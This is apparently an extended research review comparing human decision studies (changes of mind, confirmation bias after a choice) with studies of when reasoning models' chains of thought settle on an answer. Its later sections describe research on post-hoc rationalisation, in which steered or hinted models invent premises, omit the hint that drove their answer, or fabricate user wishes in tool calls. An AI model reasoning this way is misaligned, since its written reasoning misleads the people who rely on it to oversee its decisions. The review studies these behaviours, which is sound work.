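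Twenty-five people completed 900 trials each, and the analysis also included 22 people's data from another 360 trials in a brain scanner. Stronger new motion lowered confidence after a wrong choice and raised it after a right one. People changed their minds only slightly more often when the new motion was strong than when it was weak (11.7% of trials versus 10.4% in the first session, and 18.4% versus 14.8% in the scanner). A small difference is expected because strong evidence leads people to reverse more of their wrong choices but fewer of their right ones.

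The scans showed a similar pattern. In the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region researchers associate with noticing errors, activity increased as the new motion got stronger after wrong choices and decreased after correct ones. This activity tracked the evidence against the person's own choice, whether that was left or right.

The share of trials with a change of mind varies widely between these designs.

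| Study | Evidence after the first response | What counts as a change | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burk and colleagues | Signals in transit | Hand passes one side of the wedge and ends at the other target | 1–5% at the narrowest angle |
| van den Berg and colleagues | Signals in transit | Hand ends at a target for the other direction | 0.7–4.0% |
| Atiya and colleagues | None in most trials | Cursor strays well past the midline, then turns back | 3% |
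| Goueytes and colleagues | Dots stay on the screen | Cursor crosses the midline | 9.6% |
| Fleming and colleagues | A new sample of dots | Confidence in the first choice below 50% | 10–18% |

Participants changed their minds more often in the designs that gave them more evidence, as the diffusion model predicts. But the studies also differ in how hard the dots were to judge, how much effort a change took, and what the researchers counted as a change of mind, so the rates alone are not enough to determine how well people use later evidence.

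### Whether choosing biases what follows

The experiments above show that contrary evidence lowers confidence and overturns some choices, but people might still give it less weight than it deserves. Rollwage and colleagues ran three experiments on whether confidence in a first choice affects how people use a second sample of dots. Confidence usually rises with accuracy, so the researchers needed to raise confidence without raising accuracy.

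In one study, 5% of the dots moved in the wrong direction in one condition and 15% in the other. The researchers adjusted the number of dots moving in the right direction to keep accuracy the same in both. In the 15% condition, which had more motion both for and against the correct answer, the 28 participants in the first experiment were no more accurate but were 2.4 percentage points more confident on average. Participants whose confidence rose most also tended to show the largest drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69), and the other two experiments gave the same pattern. This correlation compares people with one another, so it is weaker evidence than an overall difference between the two conditions would be.

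In the second experiment, response times pointed to a shift in both the starting point and the drift, with the larger effect on the drift. In the third, 25 people did the task while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields from the participants' brain activity. The researchers trained a classifier to predict left or right choices from brain activity during the first sample, then applied it to activity during the second. This method resembles a probe on a language model's activations. They used the speed at which the classifier's output moved towards the true direction to measure how well the brain was taking in the new evidence. Faster movement predicted quicker, more accurate and more confident final answers, so the measure seems to have captured something relevant to the decision.

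After high-confidence choices, the output moved quickly when the second sample confirmed the choice but hardly moved when the sample contradicted it. Rollwage and colleagues conclude that confident people became almost blind to contrary evidence. This could only hurt their performance in this task, because the second sample always pointed to the correct answer. The researchers note that it might help when later information is distracting or misleading.

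This result has another possible explanation. Because the second sample always moved in the true direction, it contradicted the first choice only when that choice was wrong. Someone who was inclined to see leftward motion for a few trials would make confident "left" errors and would then also respond weakly to rightward dots, even if choosing had no effect. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare trials in which people choose partway through with trials in which they don't.

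Bronfman and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, used number sequences and simple visual displays to test how making a choice affects the use of later evidence. Choosing made participants' estimates of the average number less accurate, and in the visual task it made them less likely to revise a decision. In the researchers' models, a choice reduced the weight of later evidence rather than adding a fixed amount in favour of the chosen option, as a starting-point bias would.

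In the experiments in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, participants received two streams of evidence, either numbers or moving dots, and estimated the average of both at the end. Between the streams, they either made a two-way choice or gave a response unrelated to the evidence. With both numbers and dots, the second stream influenced the final estimate less after a choice than after an unrelated response. Choosing therefore seems by itself to lower sensitivity to later evidence.

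A person can become less sensitive to all later evidence without being biased towards the chosen answer. In the earlier example, odds of 4 to 1 for the current answer became even when the person halved the weight of contrary evidence of 16 to 1. Halving the weight of all later evidence would have the same effect. Supporting evidence of the same strength can distinguish the two cases, because it should raise the odds to 64 to 1 if it keeps its full weight, but only to 16 to 1 if its weight is also halved.

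Talluri and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018, which *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* discusses alongside Bronfman's work. Participants saw two samples of moving dots, made a two-way choice about the first and then estimated the average direction of both. The second sample influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the first choice than when it disagreed. TheScienceBreaker's *Our own choices generate biases for subsequent decisions*, a plain-language account of this research, gives the example of someone who has told a pollster how they will vote. The general and selective effects may be related, since in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* the participants who lost the most sensitivity overall also gave especially little weight to evidence against their choice.

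Not every experiment finds selective weighting. Fleming and colleagues tested a model that weighted confirming and contrary evidence differently, but the model that best fit their data weighted both equally and predicted higher final confidence when people had made the first choice quickly. The two results may be compatible, because Rollwage and colleagues found that the bias grows with confidence, and people tend to be more confident in quick choices. A term for speed could therefore account for part of the bias.

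Later evidence is stronger for an effect on the drift than for one on the starting point. In both experiments of *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, a participant's own first choice and confidence pushed the drift towards that choice, but the starting point shifted reliably in only one.

Biased integration fits the results in people better than the other accounts. Rationalisation cannot explain why late dots overturn wrong choices, and choosing also lowers the weight people give to later evidence, which balanced integration cannot explain. The form of the bias is less certain. Some of the reluctance to change in the reaching tasks may come from the effort of redirecting an arm, but effort does not explain why later evidence gets less weight in a final estimate, where participants have no movement to reverse.

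### Reconsidering without new evidence

The task in which participants had to wait for the dots to vanish is more like a reasoning model's situation than the bias experiments are, because in those the researchers supplied the later evidence. Atiya and colleagues analysed 2,400 trials from each of 11 people and found 775 changes of mind, with individual rates from 0.3% to 6.1%. The average was 3%, but they had left out two other participants, who changed their minds in 9% and 13% of trials.

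These changes of mind improved accuracy when the motion was fairly clear (12.8% and 25.6% coherence), because participants corrected errors more often than they introduced them. They showed no such advantage with weaker motion. The information for a better answer must already have been in their brains when they first moved, but they had not yet fully used it.

Participants sometimes began to move while the dots were still visible, despite instructions to wait. They did so in 30% of trials without a change of mind but only 18% of trials with one, so early starts do not explain the changes of mind.

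Atiya and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were, so their uncertainty-based explanation rests on the slow responses and the simulated circuit. An unsure person might also set off towards one target before deciding, and the apparent change of mind would then be a first decision.

This task cannot show whether people reconsider fairly, because it includes no later evidence for the experimenter to vary. The experiments that found a loss of sensitivity after a choice used external evidence, and people may or may not discount their own second thoughts in the same way.

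## Finding when the answer settles by interrupting the reasoning

Researchers can follow a model's choice over time by forcing an answer at many points in its chain of thought, much as the reaching experiments followed the path of the hand. In most of these studies, the model's answer stops changing around the middle of the text, and sometimes much earlier. This does not show that the model has stopped deciding, because with some methods of identifying when a model commits, even a process that never commits would appear to settle long before the end.

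### The procedure

The model first writes its whole chain of thought. The researcher then splits the text into steps, usually sentences, and builds one input with no reasoning and one ending after each step, so a trace of n steps gives n + 1 answers. The model processes each input separately, so earlier interruptions cannot influence later answers, as they might if an experimenter kept asking a person the same question.

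Researchers usually record the model's confidence too. On multiple-choice questions, they can read off the probability of each option. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. Scalena and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token, but this fails when two answers begin with the same token. In one trace that ended in 49, the other candidates included 420 and 406, which also begin with the token "4". They discarded traces with this problem. Another approach is to sample several forced answers at each point and count how many agree with the final one.

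A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may give an intermediate result rather than an answer it has settled on. One Google model often did this on competition problems, for example answering 21 while working toward 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. A person interrupted halfway through a sum might do the same.

### One large jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. They used four benchmarks: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

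They place the commitment boundary at the largest rise in confidence, which was usually far bigger than any other rise. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the median ratio of the largest rise to the second largest was 4.6. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway point between its starting and final levels in every trace.

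Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the answer settled as before, so a reader could not use them to tell whether the answer was still open.

To test the two parts of the trace, the researchers raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 solutions by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
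|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it, but the two conditions also differed in how much correct text the model could use. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, leaving only the damaged text. When they changed the later numbers, they left the original derivation in place, so the model could still rely on it. A fairer test would keep the whole trace in both conditions and change as many numbers before the boundary as after it.

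Corrupting the later text changed 28% of answers (bottom row), which is hard to reconcile with Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that this text has little or no effect on the answer. The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, since removing the text left the answer unchanged, but it still reads the text and can change its answer when the text is corrupted. Both results would follow if the later text usually agrees with the answer and therefore gives the model no reason to change it. Strict rationalisation would also require that the later reasons could not have changed the answer, whatever they were.

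The 28% may overstate how much the model considers what it reads. Late reasoning often repeats the answer, so if a corrupted sentence gives 73 where the original gave 70, the model may just copy the 73. An experimenter could check this by leaving every restated answer intact and changing only the working. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, which forced answering doesn't measure.

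### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answering with two other ways of finding the answer early. They used two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in the text, three methods tried to predict the model's eventual answer:

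- a probe, which the researchers trained on MMLU-Redux traces cut at random points
- forced answering
- a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one

A probe trained on a single token's activations did little better than chance. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most and combined their activations was successful.

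On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning "performative" when the model has an answer that its text does not yet reveal, and "genuine" when the text and the internal signals develop together. The gap between the internal signals and the text was narrower in smaller models. Among DeepSeek models of different sizes, the probe found the answer earlier in the larger ones and started near chance in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

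The researchers summarise the gap between probe and reader as the average difference in slope between their accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast, at 0.435 and 0.227. A curve's average slope is roughly its total rise, and the two curves draw together by the end, so this number mostly reflects how far ahead the probe was at the beginning. It is not separate evidence that the later steps had no effect. A student who knows the answer but writes out the working first would produce the same gap, and might still find a mistake while doing so.

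Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux show that an early answer with high confidence can either last or change. In the first, the model is asked what "New World Order" meant. It writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stays above 90% throughout. In the second, a question about Python 3, the probe reaches 90% for an answer that follows the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the model writes about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another answer.

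To find out whether such moments are typical, the researchers had Gemini label each step that backtracked, reconsidered something or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe started at 90% or above and never fell below that. These traces had 0.020 labelled steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues infer that the labelled steps usually express real uncertainty.

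Three things weaken this inference. Any trace in which backtracking pushed the probe's confidence below 90% automatically went into the less confident group, so part of the difference comes from the sorting rule. Harder questions might also produce both more doubt and more backtracking without one causing the other. Finally, the confident traces still had nearly half as many labelled steps as the rest, and by the researchers' own reasoning those steps would be performative.

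If backtracking changes the model's mind, it should occur close to shifts in the model's answer. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked the ten steps around them. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the labelled steps tended to come before the shifts. The patterns also varied with the window size and threshold, so the study links backtracking to uncertain questions but not reliably to the moments when the answer changes.

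### When the last switch comes

Another way to mark commitment is to take the last time the forced answer changes. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for several models on four kinds of task in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They report that Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

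The averages combine very different tasks. When the model had to choose a software tool, its forced answer never changed in 97.7% of cases. The figure was 58.6% on multiple-choice questions and 19.4% on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The early answer on the tool task may reflect how easy the choice was more than how the model reasons. Even on three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the forced answer last changed.

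Many switches lasted only a sentence or two before the answer returned to the previous option, so Datta and colleagues also calculated results that counted a new answer only if it lasted for several consecutive steps. On the numerical problems, this smoothing reduced Qwen3-4B's average from 7.2 switches to 1.6. The headline figures appear to rely on it. Without smoothing, the answer changed in 43% of queries and about 550 tokens followed the last change, averaged across the four tasks. Some of the brief switches may be noise from the interruption. But when two answers are almost equally likely, small pieces of evidence should repeatedly change which one is ahead, and smoothing removes those changes too.

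In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small text grid, choosing one of four moves at each step. They interrupted the model's reasoning at about 77 points in each of 1,276 decisions. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six switches in the preferred move.

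Repetition in the text does not explain the growing preference for the eventual move. The average probability of that move rose from 0.35 to 0.92, and the rise was nearly the same at points before the text had proposed any move. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could find a sentence announcing the choice, the forced answer had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

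Okcu and colleagues used a language model to label the sentences in the reasoning by function. By this measure, problem-solving rose from 25% of sentences before the last switch to 45% after it, when the preferred move had settled. Descriptions of the grid fell from 68% to 29%. Only 12% of the sentences after the switch stated a conclusion, so most of the later text was not restating the choice.

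### Markers chosen in hindsight

Any sequence that changes at all has a last switch, so a last switch alone does not show commitment to an answer. Ten coin tosses will almost always include a change between heads and tails, and every toss after the last change will show the same side.

The drift-diffusion model gives a closer comparison. Remove the drift and the bounds, so that the running total x starts at zero and moves only by noise, and let its sign stand for the current answer. The chance that the last change of sign comes before a fraction u of the total time is

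P(last change before u) = (2/π) arcsin √u

This probability equals one half when u is one half, so the median last switch comes midway. An observer who checks the sign at 77 evenly spaced points sees about five changes on average, most of them early. Okcu and colleagues found a median last switch at 0.49 and six switches.

The position of the last switch cannot by itself show that the language model had committed to a move, because a process with no commitment can also produce a median last switch halfway through. The model did differ from a random choice between two options. About 77% of its preferred moves along the way were among the best available, it had four options, and the prompt alone made some moves more likely than others.

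Hindsight affects another of the study's results. Okcu and colleagues report that when the probability of the move the model eventually made was above 0.9, the model still switched at least once later in 8.9% of cases. This figure counts only cases in which the model left a move and came back to it. If the model was 95% confident of going left but finally went right, its confidence in left is excluded. Measuring how often confident choices change would require using the probability of whichever move was leading at the time.

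Scalena and colleagues' rule places the boundary at the largest jump in confidence, so it can detect some drops that follow an early jump but not others. Suppose confidence in the final answer jumps from 10% to 90%, falls to 40% and recovers to 95%. The first jump is the largest, so the drop comes after the boundary, where the researchers could have seen it. They saw no fall below the halfway level in any trace, which is evidence of stability. But if confidence jumps from 10% to 80%, falls to 5% and recovers to 95%, the recovery is the largest jump and becomes the boundary. The drop then counts as part of the reasoning before commitment.

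A lasting change of mind is even harder to find after the boundary. If confidence means the probability of the final answer, any answer the model later abandoned must come before the jump towards its replacement. The paper's main definition of confidence, however, uses the probability of whichever answer is leading, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer. Under the main definition, the largest jump could land on an answer that the model later drops, although the forced answer at the boundary matched the final one in every trace that the researchers kept for the corruption test.

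Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. Almost all the remaining traces start without the right answer and end with it. This selection makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it removes the cases in which a model keeps a wrong answer to the end. Going by the diffusion model, those cases would be the best test of rationalisation.

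If commitment instead means the *first* confident answer, changes of mind were common in the same data. In one of the paper's comparisons, 1,789 of gpt-oss-20b's 4,366 traces on MATH-500 (41%) contained at least one "mid-guess", a confident forced answer that differed from the final one. On GPQA-Diamond, 409 of 626 did (65%). Some mid-guesses were probably unfinished calculations, like the 21 on the way to 70, so 41% and 65% are better read as upper limits on the share of these traces with a change of mind.

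A marker without hindsight must use only what has happened so far. One option is to fix a confidence level in advance, take the first answer that reaches it, and count every later change. Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe that comes close to avoiding hindsight, though they assigned its training labels in hindsight. It uses the activations up to the current sentence to predict whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On new MATH-500 traces, the probe predicted a final answer too early in 2% of cases for Qwen3-14B, 6% for gpt-oss-20b and 16% for Gemma.

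Experimenters can train animals to signal that they have reached a decision before they report their choice. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look at a neutral target when they finished judging the motion of dots, and only later at a target that gave their choice. A reasoning model could similarly write an agreed word when it has settled on an answer, without naming the answer, though it might write the word out of habit.

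### Steps that average into a ramp

The studies also disagree about how the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues describe a sudden jump, while Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process. Averaging across traces can make sudden jumps look gradual. If confidence in each of three traces jumped from 10% to 90% in a single step, but at different times, the average would rise in three smaller steps.

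| Share of the reasoning written | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no single trace was ever at 37% or 63%. With hundreds of traces, it would rise smoothly. The slow rise that Boppana and colleagues found on hard questions is also an average across traces, so it does not show that confidence grew slowly on any one question. The same is true of the rise from 0.35 to 0.92 in the grid task. The six switches per decision are better evidence against a single jump, because Okcu and colleagues counted them within each trace before averaging.

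Lining traces up can cause the opposite mistake. If a researcher aligns noisy ramps at each trace's largest rise, the average will show a jump there, because that is where noise pushed confidence up the most. Scalena and colleagues make a better argument by comparing the largest rise with the second largest inside each trace. They also point out that confidence is nearly always close to its lowest or highest level, but a steady process could produce that too. If the log-odds of an answer climb evenly from −10 to 10 over 100 sentences, the probability is below 10% or above 90% for about 78 of them. The largest and second-largest rises would then be almost equal, so the observed ratio of 4.6 between the two is much stronger evidence for a jump.

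Neuroscientists have argued over the same problem for a decade. In the lateral intraparietal area of the parietal cortex, neurons seem to fire faster and faster as a monkey gathers evidence for one option. Researchers long saw this ramp as the brain's running total of the evidence, but it came from averaging many trials. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In one, the firing rate drifted towards a bound, and in the other, it jumped once, up or down, at a time that varied between trials. The jumping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better.

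Latimer and colleagues cautioned that the whole group could still ramp if different neurons jump at different times during the same decision. They added that these neurons might only receive the result of a decision the brain makes elsewhere.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the comparison between the two models was unfair because the jumping model could place its jump at any time, while the drifting model had to start at a fixed time on every trial. If a monkey gathered evidence for a short period that started at different moments on different trials, its neurons' firing would therefore seem to jump. They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each favouring one option by a known amount. The neurons changed their firing by graded amounts with each shape, which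 a single jump cannot explain.

In *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied that these points went beyond what they had claimed. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* used more flexible versions of both models and again found that more neurons fitted the jumping model than the ramping model. But more recent recordings, which can capture hundreds of neurons during one decision, further support drift-diffusion, according to Talluri and Nienborg (2024) in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*.

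Researchers of language models have an advantage here because forced answering lets them measure confidence after every sentence of a single trace. To compare the ramp and jump models fairly, they still need to fit the ramp's starting time and slope as well as the time of the jump. The experiment with shapes also suggests a more direct test, in which researchers add pieces of evidence of known strength and measure how far each one moves the answer.

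Even a real jump in confidence is compatible with evidence integration. A calculation such as the decimal conversion in the base-16 trace gives no useful evidence until it is finished, so a model that weighs all the evidence fairly may still change its confidence all at once.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Some researchers treat early confidence as a warning sign. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, interrupted two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the reasoning. At each point they sampled several answers and recorded the share that matched the final one. They call confidence "progressive" if this share rises during the reasoning and "premature" if it is high from the start. Another language model then searched the reasoning for logical flaws.

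Traces with premature confidence had more flaws on all four benchmarks, but the size of the difference varied. On common-sense questions they averaged 0.47 flaws, against 0.17 in the progressive group. The averages were 5.84 and 4.36 on legal reasoning, and 2.78 and 2.50 on GPQA. On the common-sense questions, the link remained when the researchers looked only at correct answers, so wrong answers do not fully explain it.

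The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the answer was fixed and the reasoning could not change it. But the paper's example is unconvincing. The question says that James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and asks which idea he might *not* like. The model writes that James would probably favour a "control model" and answers "manual". Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but if James would favour the control model, it makes sense to choose something else. If the language model that searched for flaws often made errors like this, they could inflate the count.

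The measure of premature confidence can also misclassify traces. Gai and colleagues compute the rank correlation between confidence and position in the text, and call a trace premature if the correlation is below 0.4. The correlation measures whether confidence rises, not how high it starts. A trace with erratic confidence can therefore count as premature even if the model never committed early. And if confidence jumps from low to high within the first tenth of the text and then stays level, the correlation is 0.5, so the trace counts as progressive even though the model settled almost at once.

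The researchers also tried to change the behaviour by training models with a reward for confidence that grew as the reasoning went on. In a hard version of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, a small model trained this way reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with 19.1% under ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of traces with flaws fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the accuracy gain came from also rewarding wrong traces that had passed through the right answer. When the researchers applied the new reward only to correct traces, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points. This suggests discouraging early answers can improve reasoning, at least where a problem requires real calculation.

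To test whether early confidence reveals that a model took its answer from a clue instead of working it out, researchers need traces in which they know it did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created such traces with small models in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. In one condition, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value. In another, the model learned during training that each problem's number was also its answer. They counted a trace as a shortcut if the model was right with the clue but wrong without it.

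Shortcut traces tended to have higher confidence early on. Given a random shortcut trace and a random faithful trace, the measure ranked them correctly 78% of the time for the professor's hint on mathematics questions and 87% for the hidden pattern, compared with 50% for guessing. On coding questions, the figures were 64% and 77%. Asking the model to judge its own answer usually did no better than guessing.

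These results show that shortcuts often produce early confidence, but most early confidence could still have other causes. Suppose 5% of traces use a shortcut, and early confidence appears in 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Then only about 12% of traces with early confidence use a shortcut. A model can also be confident early because it knows the answer. Boppana and colleagues and Gai and colleagues both found early confidence more often in larger models, which generally know more.

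## Answers that can be read before the reasoning begins

Early confidence would be stronger evidence of rationalisation if the answer existed before the reasoning began and controlled what the model wrote. Researchers look for such an answer by probing the model's activations on the prompt, and use steering to test whether it influences the reasoning. They also plant hints or reverse the question to see whether the reasons change to fit the answer.

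### Predicting the answer from the prompt

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five small models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. These models reason step by step when the prompt asks them to, but they are not reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the models' activations at the colon.

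To build the probe, they averaged these activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. A new question scores higher the more closely its activations align with w.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random question the model finally answers "yes" scores higher than a random question it finally answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the AUC with how many percentage points written reasoning added, on average, to the five models' accuracy.

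| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped, and less well on tasks where reasoning did help. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between recall questions and harder ones.

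The probe may be detecting a concept related to the answer rather than the answer itself. When Cox and colleagues translated the directions into words, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A model that represents "impossible" when it processes a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima has most of what it needs to answer, but it may not yet have selected "yes, this is an anachronism".

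A probe can't always find the answer this early. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, at the end of the prompt. On four-option knowledge questions, their probe picked the model's eventual answer 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The probe could detect some signals, since it found artificial answer signals that the researchers had added, but it could have missed a signal in another form.

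### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, to push the models towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions perpendicular to w.

Steering along w flipped more answers than random steering for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the larger models, which random steering disturbed less. The abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported flips in over 50% of cases; the current abstract replaces that figure with "often".

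The researchers describe two ways the reasoning went wrong after a flip. In the first, which they call confabulation, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. When asked about a sentence on the footballer Lionel Messi, a steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. In the second, non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. In one question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, and the model had to judge whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest but judged the statement implausible.

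These clean cases were a minority. A language model sorted the flipped traces, and in a random sample of 200 it labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Another 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. In some of these, the steering had damaged the model's writing, and one contained the non-word "choyevness".

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to pick a falsehood that makes the conclusion follow. But steering towards "plausible" might also change what the model retrieves about Messi, and it would then be reasoning from a false belief rather than choosing a falsehood to fit the answer. Non-entailment is harder to explain this way, since nothing in the text supports the new answer. The researchers acknowledge that it may have a simpler cause, because they kept steering while the model wrote its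 final answer and may have pushed it directly into writing "No".

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports similar behaviour in three model families. Before any reasoning, the activations at the end of each answer option encoded a judgement of whether that option was correct. When the researchers steered these judgements to favour one option, the models invented support for it. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

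The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering along w flipped barely more answers than random steering, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that almost all their reasoning-model traces began without a confident guess, although they had excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

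### Deciding whether to use a tool

The best evidence of early answers in reasoning models comes from the choice of whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of software tools they could call. On both benchmarks they used, a probe predicted the model's choice before the first thinking token with an AUC above 0.9.

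The researchers then steered each model towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new examples each way for every combination of model and benchmark. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect was specific to the tool-calling direction. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changed which tool a model called in 56–78% of test pairs across eight models.

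In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it cannot play music. With steering, it points out the mismatch, writes that "the function is set_volume", and sets the volume to 100. Two language models classified these responses. On the first benchmark, they agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of those, the steered model had invented facts, default values or user wishes.

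Pushing the models away from a tool often made them deliberate longer instead. After a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B expressed doubt about whether it also needed the name of the state, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and ended by asking for more information. On other requests, the models deliberated just as long but still made the same tool call.

One comparison suggests that the thinking influenced the choice. When Esakkiraja and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's thinking, steering reversed fewer choices. On the first benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool succeeded in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without. The researchers steered every token, so a longer text also received more steering, but that extra steering could affect the choice only through the thinking.

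The high AUC can also be explained by the model's reading of the prompt, since whether to call a tool depends largely on whether a suitable one is listed there. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives the same warning about its own probes, which were more accurate before the reasoning than after it at identifying the type of situation a model faced. The paper attributes this to the model having understood its input.

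### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Steering forces an answer on the model by changing its internal state. A misleading hint in the prompt is a more natural way to supply an answer, and researchers know exactly which answer they supplied.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They kept only the responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

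Switches to an option other than the hinted one were uncommon, so random variation between runs explains few of the motivated cases. The hint changed the answer, and the model gave other grounds for it in its reasoning, which is good evidence of unfaithfulness. It is weaker evidence of rationalisation in the strict sense, because a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for the hinted option but still leave it able to reject that option if it found none.

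A probe on the activations before the reasoning separated motivated responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.65–0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought. But an AUC of 0.65 is not far above guessing. In many cases, either the activations before the reasoning did not yet determine whether the model would follow the hint, or they did and the probe could not detect it.

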